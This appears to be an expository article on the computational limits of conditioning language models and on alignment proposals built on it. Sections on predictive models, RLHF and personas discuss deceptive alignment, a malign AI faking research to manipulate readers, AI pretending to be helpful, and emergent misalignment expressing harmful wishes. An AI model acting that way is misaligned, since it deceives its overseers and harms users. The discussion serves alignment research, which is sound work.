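# Computational limits on conditioning generative models to behave safely

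## What does it mean to condition a generative model, and what does the simplest method cost?

A generative model is a computer program that produces random outputs, with probabilities it has learned from data. The most familiar kind is a language model, which continues a given text and will usually write a different continuation each time it is run on the same text. Conditioning a generative model on a property means keeping only the outputs that have the property, without changing their relative probabilities. A language model conditioned on "contains no instructions for making a weapon" never produces such instructions and otherwise behaves as before.

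Many proposals in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, describe a safe assistant as a pretrained model restricted to its good outputs. This definition is exact, but it does not provide a fast way to draw samples, and for some models and properties there probably isn't one. How much computation this conditioning takes is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources needed to solve problems.

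### Models, predicates and scores

The pretrained model, before any conditioning or further training, is the base model, written P. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time and draws each token from a distribution that depends on the tokens so far. The probability of a complete output x is then a product:

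P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · P(x₃|x₁x₂) · … · P(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Generation stops when the model draws a special end-of-text token. Generating a thousand tokens requires a thousand evaluations of the model, so ordinary sampling takes little compute.

A predicate E is a yes-or-no property of a complete output. P(E) stands for the chance that the base model's output has it, which is the sum of P(x) over all the outputs that do. The conditioned distribution is

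P(x|E) = P(x)/P(E) if x has property E, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by P(E) makes the probabilities sum to one again. If the base model writes one acceptable joke 3% of the time and another 1% of the time, the first is still three times as likely as the second after conditioning.

Developers often have a graded score r(x) instead of a yes-or-no test. The tilted distribution uses that score to reweight the base model P, giving each output x a probability proportional to P(x)exp(r(x)/β), where β is positive and a larger β makes the reweighting gentler. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) allows any non-negative weight in place of the exponential, which makes conditioning the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

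The exponential form comes from a common training objective. To get a new model π that has a high average score and stays close to the base model P, a developer maximises the average of r(x) under π minus β times the KL divergence of π from P. (The KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another.) If Z is the base model's average of exp(r(x)/β), the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from the tilted distribution. Only this divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π is the tilted distribution, which therefore maximises the objective. Any other model falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted distribution, so approximately optimising this objective is the same task as approximately sampling from that distribution.

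How closely tilting approximates conditioning depends on β. Suppose good outputs score 1 and bad ones 0. Tilting then multiplies the odds of a good output by exp(1/β). If the probability of a good output starts at one in a million, β = 0.1 raises it only to about 2%, while β = 0.05 raises it to 99.8%. As β goes to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the conditioned one.

### A prompt is free, a condition on the whole output is not

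The easiest predicate to condition on is that the output begins with a given string u. Dividing P(x) by P(u) cancels the factors for the tokens in u and leaves the model's ordinary next-token probabilities after u. One can therefore sample from the conditioned distribution by prompting the model with u and letting it continue. This takes no extra computation however improbable u is, so rarity alone does not make conditioning computationally hard. For example, a fifty-token prompt whose tokens each had a one-in-ten chance has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, and the model continues from it as easily as from any other.

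Most properties of interest belong to the whole output. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, give homely examples, such as a line of exactly twelve syllables or a final word that rhymes with "time". "Contains no harmful instruction" is of the same type, since a harmless opening can lead anywhere. To generate token by token under such a condition, one needs the probability of the next token a, given the partial output u and given that the finished output will have property E. The definition of conditional probability supplies it:

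P(a|u,E) = P(u)P(a|u)P(E|ua) / (P(u)P(E|u)) = P(a|u) · P(E|ua) / P(E|u)

Here ua is the partial output u with the token a added, and P(E|u), the continuation probability, is the chance that the output will have property E if the base model completes u. The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the factor by which that token raises or lowers this chance.

For example, suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, and outputs that start with A are good 90% of the time, while outputs that start with B are good 10% of the time. The overall probability of a good output, P(E), is 0.5, so the conditioned model must start with A with probability 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9. If a filter only blocks bad tokens as they come up, the output will still start with B half the time rather than 10% of the time, because neither A nor B is bad in itself.

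P(E|u) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible way of finishing the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and twenty tokens to go, there are about 10⁹⁴ endings. Some predicates have structure that simplifies the sum, but in general the model's next-token probabilities don't provide a faster way to compute it. Pachet and Roy point out that when a model fills in a blank, the text before the blank is only a prompt and needs no such sum, whereas the text after it is a condition on the future and requires continuation probabilities for every way of filling the gap.

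For graded scores, a value function replaces the continuation probability. The value of a prefix u is the average weight of the outputs that the base model would produce from u, and the probability of choosing a as the next token is proportional to P(a|u) times the value of ua. When the weights are all 0 or 1, the value of u is P(E|u). Rohatgi and colleagues note that exact values would make exact sampling efficient, but that computing them is typically intractable.

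### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to condition a model is rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs from the base model P, discards those that lack property E, and returns the first that has it. It needs only a way to sample from P and a test for E, and does not use continuation probabilities.

The method samples exactly from the conditional distribution. In each round, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular good output x is P(x), and the chance of accepting any output is P(E). An accepted output is therefore x with probability P(x)/P(E), as the definition requires.

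Each round succeeds with probability P(E), independently of the others, so the expected number of draws is 1/P(E). The actual number varies widely around this average. If P(E) is one in a million, there is a 37% chance that a million draws all fail, and a user who wants to be 99% sure of a good output must allow for about 4.6 million draws.

To handle scores, the sampler accepts an output with probability proportional to its weight. The expected number of draws is then the coverage, the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any output over the base model. For a predicate, this factor is 1/P(E) for every good output, so coverage also equals the expected number of draws in that case. For scores between 0 and R, coverage is at most exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the expected number of draws is at most about 22,000.

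An example that Rohatgi and colleagues use for another purpose shows how much sampling the continuation probabilities would avoid. A model writes a string of H letters, each a, b or c with equal chance, and the condition E is that no c appears. After h letters without a c, the continuation probability is (2/3)^(H−h). The formula then gives a and b a probability of one half each at every step, so a sampler that knows the continuation probabilities writes a string without a c in a single pass. For twenty letters, P(E) is about 0.0003, so rejection sampling needs about 3,300 complete strings on average to get one without a c, and that number grows by half with each added letter.

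### How far conditioning moves the model

Two measures of distance between distributions recur throughout the subject, and for conditioning both depend on P(E) alone.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The difference is largest for the set of all outputs that are more likely under the conditioned distribution than under the base model. These are the outputs with property E, because conditioning multiplies their probabilities by 1/P(E) and sets all other probabilities to zero. The conditioned distribution gives E probability 1 and the base model gives it P(E), so the distance is 1 − P(E).

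The KL divergence of a distribution Q from P is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over outputs x drawn from Q. When Q is P conditioned on E, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is 1/P(E) for every output drawn from Q, so the divergence is log(1/P(E)). The divergence in the other direction, of P from Q, is infinite whenever P gives bad outputs any chance, because Q gives them probability zero.

| Quantity | Good outputs 99% of the time | Good outputs one time in a million |
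|---|---|---|
| Expected draws for one good output | 1.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Draws for a 99% chance of success | 1 | about 4.6 million |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.999999 |
| KL divergence in nats (natural logarithm) | 0.01005 | 13.8 |
| KL divergence in bits (logarithm to base 2) | 0.0145 | 19.9 |

In the first column, conditioning hardly changes the model. If a single output is equally likely to have come from the base model or the conditioned one, someone guessing which produced it will be right at most 50.5% of the time. The base model can still be unsafe, because total variation distance doesn't measure how much harm a bad output does. A service that used the base model to answer a million requests a day would still give 10,000 bad answers. Conditioning would prevent them and take only about one extra draw per hundred requests.

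The second column describes what is effectively a different model, and the same guesser would almost never be wrong. The 19.9 bits of divergence also give the expected number of draws for rejection sampling, since 2 raised to the divergence in bits equals 1/P(E). Each additional bit doubles that number, and twenty bits requires about a million draws.

### Four notions of hardness

A cleverer method might avoid this computation, as one does when the condition is a prompt. Complexity theorists use a small set of concepts to show that no such method exists for some class of problems.

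An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Such algorithms are usually called "efficient" or "tractable". Exponential growth is much faster. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to complete that many. Drawing one output from an autoregressive model takes polynomial time, but rejection sampling does not when P(E) shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ. The definition is only a rough guide to what is practical, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless and an exponential one can be fine on small inputs.

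NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)" is true when a and c are true and b is false. Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and to prove that another problem is too, one shows how to translate SAT into it. NP-hardness concerns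 the worst case, and Fortnow stresses that practical solvers could keep handling the formulas people care about even if SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.

An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding problem in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") is to count the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting is never easier than deciding, since a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero, and it can be much harder. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries, is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1. In that case the permanent is the number of ways to pair off two groups of people so that everyone gets an acceptable partner, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can find one such pairing. #P matters for conditioning because a continuation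 probability is a count of good endings, with each ending weighted by its probability.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. The classic candidate is multiplying two large primes, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Formally, a polynomial-time program computes f(x) from x, but every polynomial-time program that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Basic cryptography, including encryption and digital signatures, requires such functions. Unlike NP-hardness, they guarantee hard cases that anybody can generate at random. Their existence does not depend on number theory. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) sets out a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if it is mildly hard on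 average to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set time. Mildly hard means that every fast randomised program errs on at least a small, inverse-polynomial share of random strings.

### What is still unproved in December 2026

NP-hardness and #P-hardness are proved without assumptions, but concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm exists requires one. For NP-hard problems, the assumption is P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. For #P-hard problems, it is enough to assume that counting has no polynomial-time algorithm, which follows from P ≠ NP and might hold even if P = NP. A third assumption, that one-way functions exist, implies P ≠ NP but has not been proved to follow from it. A result about conditioning therefore needs the weakest assumption if it rests on #P-hardness and the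 strongest if it rests on one-way functions.

Samplers make random choices, so hardness results for them usually assume that even randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Most theorists expect that randomness does not expand the set of decision problems solvable in polynomial time (the conjecture P = BPP), but nobody has proved this.

These assumptions deserve a fresh look because AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory during the autumn of 2026, though not P versus NP. When OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results in October, Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, observed that neither P ≠ NP nor P = BPP was on the list, "surely not for lack of trying". On 3 December, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he still believes P ≠ NP and does not expect a person or machine to prove it in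 his lifetime.

The exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three variables in each clause) takes time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm that, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), runs in time roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The algorithm also counts solutions, as does the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published two days after the date on OpenAI's paper. Both are far from polynomial time. The saving grows so slowly that at a million variables the factor multiplying n is still about 0.97, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no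 version of the algorithm will beat the best practical SAT solvers. Arguments from P ≠ NP still have their support, but those that used the hypothesis to derive a specific exponential running time for conditioning have lost theirs, although their conclusions may still be true.

The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP, by Anthropic and then OpenAI, are relevant to counting because they show that no polynomial-size scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the problem had been considered a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But an ordinary program can also inspect and branch on individual bits. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for #P problems, and whether one exists remains open.

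The picture is less clear for one-way functions, and individual candidates do fail. In July 2026 an Anthropic model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the discovery cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, and that the designers withdrew the scheme from the US government's standards process. In late November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of more serious unpublished results. No lab has published a proof that one-way functions exist or that they don't. If a hardness result for conditioning needs only some one-way function, it still holds after the break of HAWK, and would hold even if prime multiplication were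 broken too, as long as one candidate remains secure.

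## Which alignment proposals treat a safe assistant as a conditioned model?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case for getting safe behaviour by conditioning. It treats a large language model as a predictor of the world that has learned how events lead people to write things and how those writings end up in a training set. The user describes some circumstances, and the model produces the text that would probably result. In the paper's standard example, the user describes a situation in which capable people have done good work on alignment, and reads the model's prediction of what they wrote.

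### Predicting a trustworthy human

Developers commonly have a model continue a dialogue after the label "AI:", which conditions it to predict an AI system. Hubinger and colleagues consider this highly unsafe because the predicted system may itself be unsafe. They would rather have the model predict humans who do complex tasks in a world without AIs.

The description used as the condition must be chosen carefully. When GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When "ARC Technical Report" was added before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it wrote the introduction to a report that presents a full solution. The second text might not be the model's best attempt, because a condition that requires a document to claim a solution cannot also require the claim to be true.

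Jermyn (2022) had already tried much longer descriptions in *Conditioning Generative Models*. In one, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors and spends 2% of its income on alignment. These arrangements last two thousand years. Researchers then publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, which machine proof checkers and independent readers spend a century confirming. The prompt ends where the textbook's contents should begin.

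Sampling after this prompt takes no more computation than sampling after any other. But the user wants the text that an accurate model of such a world would predict, and the sample comes from the network's own distribution. To match the accurate model, the network would have to infer the circumstances behind the prompt and then predict what people in them would discover. Its training data contains nothing like this, so its predictions could be poor. Jermyn grants that most of the exciting uses become much less plausible if the model does not stay accurate under arbitrary conditions.

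Hubinger and colleagues argue that conditioning a predictive model would be safer than training an agent to do alignment research, mainly because it is less likely to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model has aims of its own and performs well in training only as a means to them. Their argument compares how much information it takes to specify different goals in a network that has already learned a lot about the world. "Satisfy human preferences" takes many bits. A deceptive model can have a much simpler goal and work out as it runs what its trainers want, so a training process that favours simple solutions may favour deception. Predicting the next token is about as simple as any deceptive goal, which removes most of deception's advantage in simplicity.

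They acknowledge a gap in the argument. A predictor must also represent which stream of data it is predicting, including in situations absent from training, and that representation could be complicated enough to make deception the simpler option again. They give two further reasons in favour of prediction: pretraining gives a model little benefit from understanding its own situation, and it does not directly reward planning over long periods. Both reasons weaken once developers add reinforcement learning.

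Even a perfect predictor can be dangerous when the condition is improbable. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance that people publish a full solution to alignment within a year, and a two-in-a-million chance that a malign AI publishes a fake one to manipulate its readers. If such a document appears, the chance that the malign AI wrote it is two in three. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without some remedy, conditioning the predictor this way is safe only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway. This danger is separate from the amount of computation that sampling requires, and a faster computer would not reduce it.

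### Prompting and fine-tuning as two ways to condition

Hubinger and colleagues count any method of producing a conditional of the pretrained distribution as conditioning. They draw on Jermyn, who treats prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) as two ways to condition a model. A prompt fixes particular tokens. Fine-tuning needs only a way to score finished outputs, so it can also target conditions such as "people will rate this text as cheerful" or "this text contains a valid game of chess".

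Jermyn argues that fine-tuning can reach any conditional in principle but not in practice. It can in principle because, for any property that the base model's outputs sometimes have, tilting by a score of 1 for outputs with the property and 0 for the rest approaches conditioning on that property as β goes to zero.

Reinforcement learning samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it only works if some of the samples are good. If one output in 10¹² has the desired property, a training run that samples a hundred million outputs has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding any that do. In nearly every such run, all the scores are zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. This happens even with properties that are trivial to check, such as beginning with the prime factors of a given large number. Fine-tuning therefore suits properties that are easy to judge and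 not too rare. A prompt can help by first making a rare property more common.

### The KL penalty as a Bayesian update

Developers usually fine-tune assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person prefers, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty turns this training into a conditioning problem.

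The objective for a new model π, with sums over all outputs x, is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/P(x))

Moving the score inside the logarithm combines the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log[ π(x) / (P(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ]

Dividing the denominator by its sum, Z, turns it into the tilted distribution, P\*(x) = P(x)exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The objective is then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ P\*)

The optimum is therefore the tilted distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that this proof is mathematically the same as the basic justification for variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian posteriors.

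To see the Bayesian update, subtract a constant from every score so that the highest is zero. This leaves P\* unchanged, and exp(r(x)/β) now lies between 0 and 1. One can read it as the probability that a judge who sees x approves of it. Bayes' rule then says

P(x | approved) = P(x) · P(approved | x) / P(approved) = P(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The base model is the prior, the score supplies the evidence, and Z is the probability that the judge approves a random output from the base model. Z therefore replaces P(E) in determining how many samples rejection sampling needs.

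Hubinger and colleagues suggest using this correspondence to choose rewards. A developer could ask people how likely an output is to have some property and use the logarithm of their answer as the reward. With β = 1, the probability of an output that people think is 90% likely to be harmless then triples relative to that of one they think is 30% likely to be harmless, as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, maximising reward puts all probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly. Suppose the base model tells two acceptable jokes 3% and 1% of the time, and the rarer one scores 1.01 while the other scores 1.00. Between these two, a pure reward maximiser always tells the rarer joke, while the tilted distribution with β = 0.1 tells it about 27% of the time, up from 25% in the base model.

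They also distinguish between defining the desired distribution and drawing from it. A developer who wants a chatbot that never curses can define the target as the base model restricted to outputs without curses, and then choose how to approximate it, for example by training with a KL penalty, rejection sampling, or adjusting token probabilities during generation. Each method can fail because the target may not express what people want, or because the method may not get close to the target. The proof that P\* is optimal does not rule out the second failure, because it does not establish how long training takes to reach P\* or whether a network of the given size can represent it.

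### Does RLHF really produce a conditioned model?

Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution, a claim they call the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". If the claim holds, developers can make an assistant safe by choosing a safe condition and a reward that selects it. If RLHF instead produces an agent that optimises for reward, perhaps deceptively, no choice of condition helps.

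They are doubtful partly because of how training might change the network. A base model must predict people who plan and pursue goals, so it contains some machinery for planning. Training on helpfulness might first make the model predict a very helpful character, then remove everything except that character's planning, which would leave an agent. Regularly mixing in the original pretraining task, or adding a KL penalty, could guard against this because the network would still have to predict text in general.

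Fine-tuning could also produce an agent in a way that doesn't depend on the order in which the network learns things. A prompt supplies the condition as input, but a fine-tuned model has to store it in its weights. If the condition is complicated, storing it may take more information than storing an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward.

A reward also does not identify a single condition. Training for helpfulness might yield the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fits the same scores. Models under these two conditions could behave very differently in situations that training did not cover. The Bayesian formula does not determine which condition a developer gets, because it describes the ideal distribution over outputs that the reward function can score, while a real network has to generalise from a finite sample of those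 outputs.

The best-known evidence against the hypothesis is mode collapse, the tendency of models trained with reinforcement learning to produce only a few kinds of high-scoring answer and drop others that are just as good. Low diversity alone is weak evidence, because a narrow condition also gives a narrow distribution. A better test compares outputs with equal scores. The tilted distribution keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model, so a model has departed from that distribution if it tells only one of two equally good jokes when the base model tells both.

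Hubinger and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write, whereas RLHF penalises it for writing things people would not, if human approval is taken as a stand-in for what people would write. If people use two phrasings equally often and a model always uses one of them, its divergence is infinite by the pretraining measure but only log 2, or 0.69 nats, by the RLHF measure.

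The pressure towards diversity can be small, because diverging from P\* lowers the score by only β times the divergence. Suppose a question has 148 equally good answers that are equally likely under P\*, and a model always gives the same one. Its divergence is log 148, about 5 nats, so with β = 0.01 it loses only 0.05 on a scale where good answers score 1 and bad ones 0. Training can therefore get within 5% of the best possible score and still produce a model whose distribution is far from the conditioned one.

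The evidence on explicit penalties is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and others, who compared KL penalties with stopping training early. At the same distance from the base model, the penalty produced a higher score from the reward model than early stopping did, but no higher true reward. Hubinger and colleagues take this to suggest that any method of keeping a model near its base may be enough. The theorem, though, applies only to the explicit penalty, and only at the optimum.

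### Assistants as selected personas

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a newer account by Anthropic researchers, proposes that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, the stage that turns this base model into an assistant, is then an update about one character, the Assistant, which it selects and refines. On this account, chatbot users are mostly talking to that character.

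The formal statement of the persona selection model begins with a distribution over hypotheses about the Assistant. Each training episode, made up of an input x and a response y, counts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that response gain weight and the others lose it, which in symbols is

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

where h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character. So the training data says something about who is speaking, and this affects answers on every subject. A score in RLHF, on the mathematical reading, only reweights the outputs it applies to.

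Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code may also start to express a wish to harm people. Suppose the Assistant is 99% likely to be conscientious and 1% likely to be malicious. A conscientious Assistant would insert a security flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34%, and after two, to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it about equally often, so the probabilities would barely change. This fits the finding that models trained on the same code with such a request added do not become broadly misaligned.

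Nobody carries out this calculation explicitly. It would require computing the probability of every training response under every possible character, then averaging over characters for each new question. Instead, developers adjust the network's weights by gradient descent, and the theory is that the result resembles the Bayesian answer. In the strictest version of this theory, which Marks and colleagues call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, the trained model is still purely a predictor with revised beliefs. They consider this view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

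In one of their experiments, models continued an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides the Assistant's task. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply, and the message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave about even odds. A model that only predicts what users write should not favour the Assistant's preferred task.

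This is less decisive than it looks, because conditioning on the whole conversation being harmless would also favour heads. The next-token formula multiplies the probability of each result by the chance that the conversation then ends harmlessly. But to turn even odds into 88 to 1, the base model would have to end harmlessly after tails at most about 1% of the time, which is a strong requirement.

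Other evidence on the persona account is also mixed. When given the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. Studies have also found internal representations that exist only after post-training, although in one study these were under 1% of the total. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model would. They expect that more post-training could make models less like their base versions, but they had not noticed the persona account becoming a worse guide to model behavior during 2025.

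### Scientist AI

All these methods start from a model trained to imitate human text. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors think this is part of the problem, since a model that imitates people may acquire human drives such as self-preservation. As an alternative, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, which conditions beliefs about the world on evidence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. It starts with a prior P₀ over causal models of the world, which favours models with short descriptions, and conditions it on a dataset Dₙ to get the posterior Pₙ(·) = P₀(·|Dₙ). A neural network called the Predictor estimates Pₙ(y|x), the probability that statement y is true given x. In the main design, this network does not start as a pretrained language model.

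The data must first be converted to separate claims from facts. Most sources become records that somebody said something, and only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements are entered as facts. For example, a Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes the fact that the society made the claim in 2025. The posterior should give the claim itself a probability near zero. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for this conversion but do not supply an algorithm.

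A second component, the Explainer, is a network that makes hard queries more manageable. It is trained to propose intermediate statements relevant to a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages its answer over a small sample of them. An exact answer would require averaging over every relevant explanation.

Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system answers and if it abstains. It withholds the answer when answering raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. If the risk is one in a million when abstaining and one in ten thousand when answering, the difference is about 4.6. Unlike a rejection sampler, this guardrail does not have to keep sampling until it finds an acceptable answer, so a stricter threshold makes it withhold more answers without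 increasing computing time.

Bengio and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable. They claim accuracy only in the limit of growing data and computation, and they propose wide safety margins and abstention for the errors that remain. Their safety argument relies instead on the claim that a Predictor could keep a harmful plan going only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many queries. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so they argue that it has no tendency to err this way.

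They prove that the chance of getting such a Predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share, before training, of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, and a factor for how much training can raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not give either number, and the argument that both are small is informal. The bound also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as when the guardrail misses a danger because the inference was too hard.

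### The computation behind each proposal

| Proposal | What the developer conditions on | What someone must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting humans (Hubinger and colleagues; Jermyn) | A prompt that describes suitable authors and circumstances | Ordinary next-token probabilities, which must stay accurate for very unusual prompts |
| Filtering the base model | A predicate of the whole output | A test of each output, and 1/P(E) draws on average |
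| RLHF with a KL penalty (Korbak and colleagues) | A score for the whole output | A network close to P(x)exp(r(x)/β)/Z, found by sampling and scoring outputs |
| Persona selection (Marks and colleagues) | Training dialogues, as evidence about the Assistant's character | A posterior over characters and its predictions, which gradient descent approximates |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | A dataset that separates facts from claims | Approximate posterior probabilities for each query, including the probability of harm |

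## How hard is it to condition a model exactly?

Sampling token by token from a conditioned model requires the probability, given the tokens so far, that the base model's finished output will have the desired property. Before any tokens are generated, this probability is P(E). Researchers who build controlled text generators have long regarded such probabilities as infeasible to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love", which is the sum of the probabilities of all texts of that length with that ending.

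A sum with exponentially many terms can still be easy to compute. For example, the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one. To prove that P(E) is hard to compute in general, one has to show that a fast method for computing it would also solve another problem believed to be hard. Pachet and Roy do this with #SAT, the #P-hard problem of counting the assignments that make a logical formula true.

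### A model that checks a formula

The proof starts from any formula φ with m variables, written as a list of clauses that must all hold. From φ, Pachet and Roy build an autoregressive model with five tokens: 0, 1, two filler tokens and the end-of-text token. The model generates text as follows.

1. In each of the first m positions it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever came before. With 1 read as true and 0 as false, these bits assign a value to every variable.
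2. At position m+1 it checks whether the assignment makes φ true. If so, it ends the text there.
3. If not, it writes one of the two fillers, each with probability one half, and ends the text at position m+2.

Ordinary sampling from this model is fast, because the only real work is checking one assignment against the clauses. Now let E be the property that the text ends at position m+1. Anyone can test an output for E by counting its tokens. But an output has this length exactly when its bits satisfy φ, and each string of m bits has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so

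P(E) = (number of assignments that satisfy φ) / 2ᵐ

A fast method for computing P(E) in every such model could therefore be used to count the satisfying assignments of any formula quickly. Building the model from the formula is quick because the model's description is little more than the formula itself, and multiplying P(E) by 2ᵐ then gives the count. So computing P(E), which Pachet and Roy call the normalising constant Z, is #P-hard.

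Two of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula (v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃) and (not v₂ or not v₃). If v₁ is true, the second clause forces v₃ to be true and the third then forces v₂ to be false, which gives 101. If v₁ is false, the first clause forces v₂ to be true and the third then forces v₃ to be false, which gives 010. So Z = 2/8 = 1/4, and rejection sampling needs four draws on average. With a hundred variables and a single satisfying assignment, it would need about 10³⁰ draws.

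The condition is simple, since texts of one fixed length form a regular language, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The task is hard because the model's last step can depend on all the preceding text, and it is easy for models with only a few internal states. Pachet and Roy extend the result to verse with an exact number of syllables by giving every token one syllable, so that the syllable count equals the length.

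### Next-token probabilities as ratios of counts

Write N(u) for the number of satisfying assignments that begin with the bits u. After u, the model still has m − |u| bits to write, where |u| is the length of u, so the continuation probability P(E|u) is N(u)/2^(m−|u|). In the formula for conditioned next-token probabilities the powers of two cancel, and the probability that the next bit is a becomes

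P(a|u,E) = ½ · P(E|ua) / P(E|u) = N(ua) / N(u)

For the example formula, the counts are:

| Bits so far | Satisfying assignments that begin this way | Continuation probability | Conditioned probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0/1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| 00 or 11 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The conditioned model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability for the first bit, which determines the remaining bits. The base model writes 00 or 11 half the time, and then no third bit can make the output satisfy the condition. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 only because one of the two solutions starts with 0 and the other with 1. For the formula "v₁ or v₂" on its own, two of the three satisfying assignments start with 1, so the conditioned model must start with 1 two thirds of the time.

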